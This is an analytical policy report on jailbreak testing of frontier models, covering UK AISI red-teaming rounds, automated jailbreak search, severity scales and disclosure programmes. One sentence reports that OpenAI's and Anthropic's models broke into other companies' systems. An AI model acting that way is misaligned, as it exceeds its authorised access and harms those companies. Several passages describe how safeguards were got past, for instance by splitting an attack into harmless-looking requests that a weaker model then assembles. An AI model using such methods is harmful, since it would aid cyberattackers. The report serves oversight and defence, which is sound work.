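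Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that both the left and the right pressed for the framework to be published, and that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner also asks whether the arrangement stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would seriously weaken the evidence about jailbreaks, because UK AISI produced the most important public findings on both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, describes the American testing body as a "bit player" and its British counterpart as far larger and more powerful.

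On 29 September the administration added a second voluntary arrangement, a one-page accord in which six companies promised internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). In early December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027 (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

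The accord is partly a response to a problem other than jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted over the summer that their models had broken into other companies' systems, and the companies promised controls to prevent such break-ins. An external auditor could still provide useful evidence about jailbreaks, for example by confirming that a developer deployed the same safeguards it tested. The companies haven't publicly committed to that check.

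### The limited release of GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 came out before the framework was ready, so its release was in effect an informal trial of the order's approach. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave access to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June. The company says it told the government who was taking part, but officials did not necessarily approve each partner. OpenAI released all three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to the public on 9 July.

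The public evidence also came out in two stages. The preview card's safeguards chapter describes OpenAI's automated attacks, but not the work of UK AISI or of four private red-teaming organisations whose access began on 3 June. Their results appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on the day of general release. Outside experts therefore could not discuss UK AISI's jailbreaks before everyone could use the model.

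In the full card, OpenAI says that the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three models, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. If traffic and definitions had stayed the same, the earlier safeguards could have caught at most about a tenth of the potentially harmful activity. OpenAI probably widened the safety margin, at least in part. It calls its approach more conservative and acknowledges that it inconveniences harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

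A separate test measured how often the monitoring system flags high-risk activity. In a deliberately difficult set, it caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases and 94.8% of the biology cases. The preview card gave 81.6% for cybersecurity, so either the system or the test changed slightly within two weeks. The figure for prompts alone rose from 71.6% to 74.9%. Although these differences are small, they are a reason for a test report to identify the version it covers.

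### 700,000 hours of automated search

OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A thousand of these chips would take about 29 days to do this much work. The search methods included reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model learns from its successes and failures.

OpenAI combined its best automated attack with CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to see how much a jailbreak would help an attacker. A run counted as a success only if the model solved the task while getting past all the safeguards over hundreds of tool calls.

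| GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, initial safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after repairs | 0% |

A simple success rate would combine the effect of the safeguards with any loss of ability caused by the jailbreak, but this design separates them. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, unlike the disguises in Anthropic's January study, which made answers much worse. The safeguards therefore accounted for nearly all of the drop to 10%. This is much better evidence than a count of refusals, because it measures how much of the dangerous work an attacker could complete.

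The final 0% applies only to one attack that OpenAI already knew about. Like Anthropic's 99% for Amazon's technique, it doesn't show whether variants would work. The GPU hours don't show this either, because they measure OpenAI's search effort rather than the difficulty of finding a jailbreak. Human testers were still finding universal jailbreaks by other means.

### Reproducing, repairing and retesting

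UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds. After each round, it reported the jailbreaks it had found to OpenAI, which tried to fix them before the next. OpenAI acknowledges that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round. Some let the model complete long agentic tasks that involved finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. UK AISI often developed these jailbreaks within hours, and they did not appear to reduce the model's hacking ability.

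OpenAI describes its response to a reported jailbreak as a cycle in which it reproduces the attack, changes the safeguards, and runs the attack again to see whether the change worked. Reproducing the attack confirms the report and gives engineers something to measure. The retest is most informative if the people who found the jailbreak also try to adapt it, because they know which parts of the attack are easy to replace.

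OpenAI says it mitigated all the findings of the four private organisations before launch. For the specific jailbreaks UK AISI reported, it says only that it "worked to reproduce and mitigate" them, and it gives no result from a retest by the institute. When OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public, UK AISI, its most successful tester, expected further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

Unlike an ordinary attacker, UK AISI could read the exact policy wording and the monitor's reasoning, and it saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An attacker who sees only a block has to work out the reason by trial and error, so a jailbreak that took the institute hours could take an outsider days or weeks. OpenAI could test this by giving a second team of similar skill only ordinary accounts and comparing how long each team takes. UK AISI's extra access is still valuable before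 launch because it lets testers find weaknesses sooner.

A team that succeeded in every round won't necessarily succeed in the next. If there were three rounds, a team with only a 37% chance in each would succeed in all of them about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The rounds also weren't identical trials, because OpenAI changed the system between them. But UK AISI's own expectation and the short development times suggest that the true chance was much higher than 37%.

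The best evidence of progress would be how long the experts took to find a jailbreak in each round. An increase from, for example, six hours to 20 and then 80 would show that the repairs were making the whole system harder to break. If the time stayed at about six hours, OpenAI was removing individual jailbreaks while leaving many others that were just as easy to find. OpenAI hasn't published the times by round, and its statement that they were often a matter of hours gives little sign of steady improvement.

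### Does a chain of barriers stop severe harm?

OpenAI accepts the remaining risk mainly because it believes severe harm requires many successful steps. In its threat model, a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that if each exchange needed its own jailbreak, performance would fall and the attacker's cost would rise exponentially. It therefore worries less about jailbreaks that work for only one task.

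The argument depends on whether an attacker can retry a blocked step. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the safeguards block 80% of attempts at each, independently. The chance of passing all ten on the first try is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. But if the attacker can repeat a blocked step, each step takes five attempts on average, and the whole attack takes 50. The average number of attempts then grows in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially.

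If every block sends the attacker back to the beginning, the same attack takes about 12 million attempts on average. Account bans and lost progress could make a chain of barriers this effective. OpenAI can move a suspicious account to stricter settings, restrict its access to cyber capabilities or ban it. But a banned attacker may keep the code that the model has already written and continue from another account. The real number of attempts therefore lies somewhere between 50 and 12 million, and a regulator can't narrow that range without data on how quickly OpenAI acts against accounts.

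Against a universal jailbreak, the barriers are no longer independent, because one method gets past all of them. The jailbreak must still be reliable, since one that works 99% of the time at each step would get through 100 steps without a block in 37% of attempts, and one that works 95% of the time would do so in fewer than 1%. UK AISI's jailbreaks were reliable enough for long agentic tasks, so OpenAI's argument offers little reassurance about an attacker who has one of them. OpenAI recognises this and therefore concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks. UK AISI's repeated success in finding them is evidence against the most important part of OpenAI's argument.

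Outside the conversation, an attacker still needs a way into the target and has to avoid its defenders. The model's abilities are also limited. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found serious flaws in well-protected software but didn't produce a complete working exploit on its own. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for hacking ability, found that the model still struggled with hardened targets and with keeping its operations hidden.

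The chain argument is fairly convincing for an attack on a power grid or an international banking system, but much less so for a break-in at a small firm with nobody watching the network. GPT-5.6 Sol completed UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network in seven of ten attempts, up from two for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small companies with weak security once it was inside their networks. OpenAI says, however, that it also designed the safeguards to prevent broad attacks on such targets.

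### Why GPT-5.6 stayed available

The government's response to GPT-5.6 is hard to reconcile with what it had done to Fable 5 in June.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First release | To the public, 9 June | To trusted partners, 26 June |
| UK AISI's findings before public release | Partial jailbreak, with some multi-step work | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| Jailbreak that prompted government action | Amazon's disputed narrow finding | None reported |
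| Outcome | Offline for 18 days | Public on 9 July |

UK AISI had a short time to test Fable 5 and much longer, privileged access to GPT-5.6, so its results don't prove that GPT-5.6's safeguards were weaker than Fable 5's. But if officials had judged the two models by the breadth of their known jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 would have fared worse.

Timing is the best-supported explanation. UK AISI reported its findings to OpenAI before public release, so the company could work on repairs while few people had access. Amazon's finding reached the White House two days after Fable 5's public release. A government can ask for a short delay much more easily than it can arrange a recall, and a delay harms the developer less. By late June, OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and had a strong reason to agree to a delay. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the July launch,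 and that Google later gave the government early access to a cyber model too.

Relations with the administration may also have mattered. Officials had complained that Anthropic released Fable 5 without waiting for the voluntary review process, whereas OpenAI showed them its plans and accepted their request. The administration was also hostile to Anthropic before the jailbreak, as the removal of CAISI's new head in April had shown. Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks* mentions an earlier move that some saw as revenge on Anthropic for its stated position. It is reasonable to suspect that officials would have treated the same jailbreak differently if OpenAI had owned the model, but this evidence doesn't prove it.

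A third explanation is that officials considered Mythos more dangerous than anything OpenAI had, which was their stated reason for not worrying about jailbreaks of other models. Mythos 5 may be better at writing exploits, but UK AISI had already found GPT-5.5 roughly equal to Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.6 did considerably better on the simulated network. The difference in capability was therefore probably too small to explain such different treatment on its own.

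American officials may also have been unaware of how often UK AISI had succeeded. OpenAI didn't publish those results until the day of general release, and no public account shows what it had told the government by then. If officials did know, they evidently accepted continuing repair from OpenAI when they had not accepted it from Anthropic two weeks earlier. A developer comparing the cases would learn to involve the government early, but would learn very little about how strong its safeguards need to be.

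### What trusted users can reveal

A limited release is a good way to measure false positives. Vetted security professionals do the kind of work that cyber classifiers most often block by mistake, and they can explain what they were trying to do. If they sent 10,000 legitimate requests and the safeguards blocked 2%, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points. These users can also find faults in the software around the model and discover model abilities that a fixed set of test tasks misses.

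Trusted users reveal far less about jailbreaks because few of them have reason to attempt one. Suppose one person in 10,000 would seriously try to misuse a model. A preview with 5,000 randomly chosen users would include an average of 0.5 such people, and vetting would reduce that further. A public release to 100 million people would include 10,000. One would therefore expect few jailbreak reports from a preview whether the safeguards are strong or weak.

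Partners also use accounts tied to their real names, so they don't test whether a banned user can return under a new one. Some may have permission for sensitive work that the public version would block. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified defenders such permissions, and their use of the model can't show how well the stricter public settings work. For the same reason, the early return of Mythos 5 provided no evidence about Fable 5's safeguards.

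The GPT-5.6 preview probably helped most by giving OpenAI time. The company said it would keep testing during those 13 days, while few people could exploit whatever the testers found. The safeguards chapter of the July card does not include any data on jailbreaks, misuse or false-positive rates from the partners' own use. A regulator could learn more from a similar preview by having some partners use the same configuration the public would get and paying others to attack it from ordinary accounts. It could also set a condition for moving to the next stage, such as a minimum number of hours of expert testing without a new universal jailbreak. Going by OpenAI's account, UK AISI's rounds of testing would not have met such a condition when GPT-5.6 opened to the public.

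## Scoring a jailbreak's severity, and who does the scoring

In the summer of 2026, the US government forced one model offline over a disputed narrow jailbreak and left another on the market after testers had found universal ones. Officials had no agreed way to compare the two cases. Both models' safeguards had been broken, as have those of every other system UK AISI has tested, so a yes-or-no test can't distinguish them. With a shared severity scale, a government can judge how serious a jailbreak is and decide in advance which ones justify taking a model offline or keeping it offline.

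Anthropic and the White House began working on such a scale within days of the export controls. POLITICO's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules*, which relies on two unnamed officials, describes talks about common benchmarks for future jailbreaks. The benchmarks would cover how far an attacker had bypassed the safeguards, which capabilities that exposed and what the practical consequences were. POLITICO inferred from the talks that both sides accepted that no model can be completely immune. That inference is hard to reconcile with the reports that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass.

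According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the Commerce Department's own standards institute, NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale just after Fable 5 returned. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies helping to write it, so the company whose report led to the shutdown is helping decide how to rate future jailbreaks.

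The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
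| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

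Capability gain, which concerns skill at hacking, is easy to confuse with ease of weaponization, which concerns skill at prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter a week to operate but produces an exploit few human hackers could write would score high for gain and low for ease. Anthropic also lowers the score for gain if much of the output is wrong. If only one in 20 of the vulnerabilities a model reports is real, the attacker needs the same expertise to pick it out that the model was supposed to replace.

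The scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each several times more serious than the last. Addition suits such a scale because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the quantities behind them. If each point on any axis tripled the danger, for example, a jailbreak with *s* points would be 3^*s* times as dangerous as one at the bottom of the scale.

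But adding the scores overstates the severity of a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new. Such a jailbreak adds no danger, however many people know it, yet a zero for capability gain doesn't cancel the other scores. A famous prompt that gets a model to explain a textbook attack could score highly for breadth, ease and discoverability without helping any attacker. Anthropic therefore stops the scoring when capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the company's examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while an example of SQL injection (a way of slipping commands to a website's database) taken from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

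A total also doesn't show which axes a jailbreak's points came from. A jailbreak with four points for capability gain and none for anything else gets the same total as one with a single point on each of the four axes. The first could be a secret technique that produced one devastating exploit, while the second could be a mildly useful trick.

Anthropic deals with such cases by letting the scorer raise the level above the calculated one. For example, the scorer can raise it when a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The scorer can also raise it when the developer has no repair available in the near future, or when the jailbreak could combine with other unrepaired ones into something materially worse.

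The scorer may never lower the calculated level. The draft gives no detailed reason for this rule, but the developer will often be the scorer, and it has a commercial interest in a low rating. Without the rule, a company could calculate a CJS-3 and then cite some special circumstance to lower it to a CJS-1. But a developer that wants a low rating can still choose low scores on the axes, and a zero for capability gain ends the scoring immediately.

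### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a logging component very widely used in Java software, and it let an attacker run code on a server by getting the server to log specially written text.

A jailbreak's severity depends partly on what other tools can do at the time. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then, so the jailbreak would be severe. If someone jailbroke a model today and it found Log4Shell in the same way, the capability gain would be zero and the rating would be CJS-0, because the flaw is now famous and every scanner detects it.

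This is a sensible way to measure added risk, but it means that a severity score can become outdated and should be dated. The score also depends on the model. In the Firefox exploit test, Mythos 5 succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model in June. By September the company had Opus 5, which succeeded in 52.4% of attempts, against 98.0% for the new Mythos 5.1. A jailbreak that removed every cyber safeguard would therefore have given users ten times the next model's success rate in June but less than twice that model's rate in September, even though the model behind the safeguards had become more dangerous.

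Opus 5 also has cyber safeguards, so an attacker might have to jailbreak it too. The scale doesn't make clear whether a model that must first be jailbroken counts as an existing tool, since Anthropic's description covers scanners, exploit frameworks and other "publicly deployed resources". FAR.AI's tests in July show how much this matters. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300.

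If jailbroken rival models count as existing tools, the least careful developer sets the baseline, and Anthropic could rate a break of Fable 5 as harmless because xAI's safeguards are weak. If they don't count, the scale will exaggerate the severity of some jailbreaks, since an attacker with $300 can get the same help from Grok for any task Grok can do. A regulator could ask for both scores, and the gap between them would show how much of the risk comes from other companies' models.

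### How Amazon's finding might score

The finding that took Fable 5 offline is a good test of the scale. The scores below are illustrative and unofficial, based on the public accounts.

| Axis | Evidence | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | All eight other models Anthropic tested reproduced the exploit demonstration | Zero |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several vulnerabilities, in existing and newly written code | Low to medium |
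| Ease of weaponization | The rewording was simple, but the researchers assembled the test scripts by hand | Low to medium |
| Discoverability | Amazon had it within two days of launch, and the press has since described it | Medium in June, high now |

Capability gain, the first row, is zero, so the finding is CJS-0 whatever the other three scores are. But if someone showed that the same technique could get even one exploit out of Fable 5 that weaker models couldn't write, capability gain would rise above zero and the other scores would count. The total could then be high, because the technique is now well known.

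In CJS terms, Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about the first row. Using the scale would have made clear to both sides why they needed to try the technique on harder tasks, though it wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

Anthropic has since changed which requests it blocks. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, the new model will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. Anthropic still blocks such searches in compiled programs, because people who examine software without its source code are more often attackers. Its policy also lets the model write inputs that demonstrate some known flaws. In September, any customer could therefore ask for much of what Amazon's researchers had needed workarounds to get from Fable 5 in June.

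This supports Katie Moussouris's view that the output in Amazon's report was ordinary defensive work. It also means a developer can reduce its number of jailbreaks by permitting what it used to block. When a developer reports fewer or milder jailbreaks, a regulator should check whether the list of blocked activities has shrunk.

### The CNAS axes and a standing process

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS proposed four axes for scoring a jailbreak's severity. They overlap with Anthropic's but apply to any field, including biological and chemical weapons.

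| CNAS axis | From lowest to highest | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt; many in one field; many across several fields | Breadth |
| Depth | One question and answer; a longer conversation; long agentic work | No direct equivalent |
| Unlocks | Mild or already available capabilities; severe harm otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | One sophisticated team; groups that share methods; a published technique; a published prompt | Discoverability |

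Depth is the most useful addition because it would let a CNAS assessor record directly that UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 couldn't reliably complete long tasks. Anthropic's scale could reflect that weakness only through capability gain or ease of weaponization, where a reader couldn't distinguish it from poor output or difficult prompting.

Anthropic's scale has the advantage of a rule for combining the scores. CNAS leaves the overall judgment to officials, so two assessors could give the same scores on all four axes and still recommend different responses. Neither scale has an axis for the chance that the developer will catch the attacker, although Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5 relied heavily on monitoring. A jailbreak that takes 500 attempts from one account is less dangerous if those attempts are conspicuous, because the developer is more likely to notice them.

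CNAS gives more attention than Anthropic to who should do the assessment. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. The agencies would receive each report, reproduce the attack and its variants, and test the attack on models from across the industry before judging its severity. They would then coordinate information sharing within the government and decide what the public could safely learn. They would also meet developers monthly to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

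The response would depend on the jailbreak's severity. If it was mild, the developer would fix only that jailbreak. For more severe jailbreaks, the options are broader changes to the safeguards, then restricting access to people with verified identities, and finally cutting off public access. The government could also help the likely targets, for instance by strengthening computer systems that a newly unlocked capability threatened.

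If this process had existed in June, it would have produced the two results missing from the public record, a test of variants and a government comparison with other models. It would also have given officials several options short of a shutdown. But the proposal sets no deadlines, and a slow assessment would do little for a developer whose product is offline. The proposal also relies on CAISI, an agency that the administration had reportedly told to stop publishing its test results. If CAISI and the NSA controlled the publication of every serious jailbreak and published nothing, outsiders would know even less than they do now.

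### The case against letting developers grade themselves

For now, developers do most of the grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that developers have an incentive to grade leniently. Companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside red-teaming, and admitting that someone has found a universal jailbreak weakens that claim. Most rubrics are also secret and differ between companies, so one developer may treat a finding as an emergency while another gives it little attention.

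Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers and would benefit if people who do so were treated better, but their description of the rules is easy to check. Anthropic decides awards in its bounty for universal jailbreaks by its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal grading rubric. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before launch, yet Gleave reports that they still dispute the severity of its findings and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

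A regulator can test whether grading is consistent by having two teams score the same jailbreaks without seeing each other's results. Even honest teams will sometimes disagree. If they agree on each of the four axes 80% of the time, independently of the other axes, they will give identical scores on all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Their overall levels will match more often, since different scores can lead to the same level. A developer's scores would suggest bias if they were usually lower than the outside team's, especially if the developer often gave zero for capability gain where the outside team didn't.

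Confidentiality agreements make such checks difficult. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, people who join Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty programmes for biological and chemical jailbreaks may not disclose what they find without permission. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe the agreements can prevent a researcher from warning a government, and they find it unclear whether a researcher may tell a competitor that a jailbreak also works on its model. If a developer tells a regulator that it knows of no serious jailbreak, the people best placed to contradict it may have agreed not to.

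Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer repairs the weakness would give it to attackers. Software companies and researchers long handled the same problem with an embargo of a few months, after which the researcher could publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to return to that model. Their proposal would let the agreements keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret permanently, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and to inform governments and other affected developers.

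Many companies offer no suitable channel for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability reporting programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

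Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong tool, and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. The two authors tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a jailbreak method, and they got no confirmation that anyone had received the report. They also dispute Google's premise, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples. Google is probably right that no programme will end jailbreaks, but that doesn't justify making known ones hard to report.

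Legal worries may explain some of the silence. A developer that acknowledges a report creates a record that a future plaintiff could use to prove negligence. Researchers face legal risk too, because deliberately seeking harmful output breaks most companies' terms of use, and the usual legal protection for security research may not cover jailbreaks. A regulator therefore can't assume that a company with no jailbreaks on record has strong safeguards, since the company may have nobody reading the reports it receives.

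### Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic does better on cybersecurity. When it published the CJS draft, it also opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a website through which companies receive reports of security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the programme markedly more transparent than usual. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

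Biological and chemical jailbreaks remain under the older, closed terms, although they could be at least as dangerous as cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since after June Anthropic badly needed to show that it could handle cyber jailbreaks properly. If they are right, the shutdown led to more open terms for cyber jailbreaks after years of argument about disclosure had failed to do so.

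The open programme's main weakness is that it doesn't pay testers. The best attacks in Anthropic's January study took individual testers days of work, and the company was offering large rewards at the time. Few professionals will work that long for nothing, so the programme will probably attract jailbreaks that are quick to find and miss those that take days. Anthropic has argued that without well-paid legitimate channels, a researcher may be tempted to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

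Even so, an open channel can provide evidence that testing before launch can't, because it continues for as long as the model is on sale and draws on people the developer would not have thought to hire. To use that evidence, a regulator needs to know how many reports arrived, how many were valid, what severity level each received and how long repairs took. The robustness section of the Fable 5.1 system card, published two months after the programme was announced, has none of these figures. Even with them, a rise in reports could mean either weaker safeguards or just more people looking for jailbreaks.

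### An independent clearinghouse

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose moving the grading from developers to an independent clearinghouse. It would accept jailbreaks from outside researchers all year and check the researchers' identities. It would score every jailbreak with the same rubric, and specialists would help judge whether the output was really dangerous. The clearinghouse would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. Participating companies would fund the rewards.

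The clearinghouse would also publish how often people jailbreak each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long fixes take. Few other sources could give a regulator comparable figures for different companies. With these figures, officials considering Fable 5 in June could have checked whether Anthropic usually fixed such jailbreaks in two days or two months.

Software security has had an organisation like this since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute. It takes reports of vulnerabilities, arranges repairs among the affected companies and then publishes advisories. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI models into the centre's process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

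The analogy with software is limited because a repaired classifier may still miss variants of a jailbreak, whereas a patch usually removes a particular flaw and anyone can check that it is gone. The clearinghouse would therefore have to decide when a jailbreak counts as repaired, and a developer could dispute that decision as easily as the score. The clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for every major model, which would make it an attractive target for criminals and foreign intelligence services.

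Immediate notice to the government could also make developers reluctant to join. After what happened to Fable 5, a company might fear that an unverified report would lead to another 90-minute ultimatum. A score from someone other than the developer or its competitors would reduce that risk if officials agreed to wait for it.

Even without a clearinghouse, developers could publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals against their scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company's leaders should have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and that the company should publish how often it overrules the expert. The public could then see if a developer regularly gave jailbreaks lower severity scores than the expert did.

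### "No critical severity jailbreak" in Fable 5.1

The Fable 5.1 system card shows how a developer uses the scale. Anthropic reports that it tested Fable 5.1 and found no evidence of a critical severity jailbreak, and that the same remains true of Fable 5 and Opus 5. It describes a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to discover, easy to weaponize and universal, on a model that offers high uplift.

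| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | 11 candidate breaks, but no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could weaponize |
| Gray Swan, code | 24 files, each with a known vulnerability | Model identified flaws, but wrote no working exploit |
| Gray Swan, chat | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Useful answers to two dual-use queries |
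| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 calls per run, eight runs per model | About as robust as Fable 5 |

In one of Trajectory's 11 candidates, the model only found and repaired a vulnerability, which Anthropic now allows. In the other ten, the testers broke an attack into small requests that each looked defensive or educational, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. When they stated the aim, the safeguards blocked them. Six of the ten sessions led to no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one by bringing in a second, weaker model. In three of those, the weaker model assembled the exploit from Fable 5.1's harmless-looking pieces. In the fourth, an attack on Log4Shell, it wrote the part that aimed the exploit at its target.

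These may not count as jailbreaks, since the safeguards allowed every request on purpose. But the testers still ended up with working exploits, which are equally useful to an attacker either way. The CJS scale fits such cases badly because it rates one technique against one model, while the danger here comes from using Fable 5.1 together with a weaker model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without help. If so, the capability gain from Fable 5.1 is zero. A control experiment could test this prediction by giving the weaker model the same four tasks, testers and number of hours, but no access to Fable 5.1.

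The choice of tasks also limits what Trajectory could have found, because each task was to reproduce an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability. As in Anthropic's own Log4Shell example, finding an old flaw may give an attacker nothing new, and working exploits for many famous flaws are public too. Such tasks are safe and good for measuring whether people can get past the safeguards, but even a complete success might have scored low for capability gain. To look for a critical jailbreak, testers need at least some tasks that would give an attacker something new.

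Discoverability is a second difficulty. The draft gives a technique a zero on this axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even if it was quick to find. On Anthropic's scale, UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would count as hard to obtain because the institute reported it privately, although another skilled team might find it in an afternoon. Nearly all of contracted testers' pre-launch findings are confidential, so they will tend to score below the critical level until someone leaks them. The draft lets the scorer raise the level but doesn't require it. A better rule would score a private jailbreak by how long a second team takes to find it independently.

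The statement also covers only the top level. It could be true no matter how many CJS-3 jailbreaks there were, and Anthropic's scale calls those high severity. The company gives no CJS level for any of Trajectory's 11 candidates. Publishing a count for each level would take little work and reveal nothing useful to attackers.

Even for universal jailbreaks, the evidence from outside testers is fairly limited. Trajectory found none in 74 hours, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 25 hours for similar testers. The section on robustness lists no results from UK AISI, which had found a partial jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours. Anthropic's own attacker faced a revised set of tasks, with two removed and seven added, so its new results are comparable with the rerun for Fable 5 but not with the 5% in the June system card. Together, the tests make it unlikely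 that an easy, universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 was in circulation in September. They can't rule out one that a well-equipped team could find in a week. Anthropic doesn't claim they do, and calls jailbreaking the safeguards extremely difficult but possible.

These findings may not apply to the next release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents a more capable public model, which still sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8. A jailbreak that scored CJS-2 on Fable 5.1 could score higher on Fable 5.2 because the model behind the safeguards can do more.

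### From a company's draft to an industry framework

By November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had released the first version of its own framework for rating jailbreaks, according to Kumari in *Explained*. The framework is meant to give developers a common way to measure the severity of attacks on their cybersecurity safeguards. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that it also rates scope and ease of deployment, criteria that closely resemble those in Anthropic's draft.

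Ferreira compares the framework to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades and which Anthropic also cites as a model. The precedent is encouraging because CVSS gave companies and governments a common language, but it is also a warning because many organisations then used the score alone to decide what to repair first. Resilient Cyber cites research that found this worked no better than picking vulnerabilities at random. A CVSS score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced score-based repair deadlines for federal bodies with a decision procedure that considers such facts.

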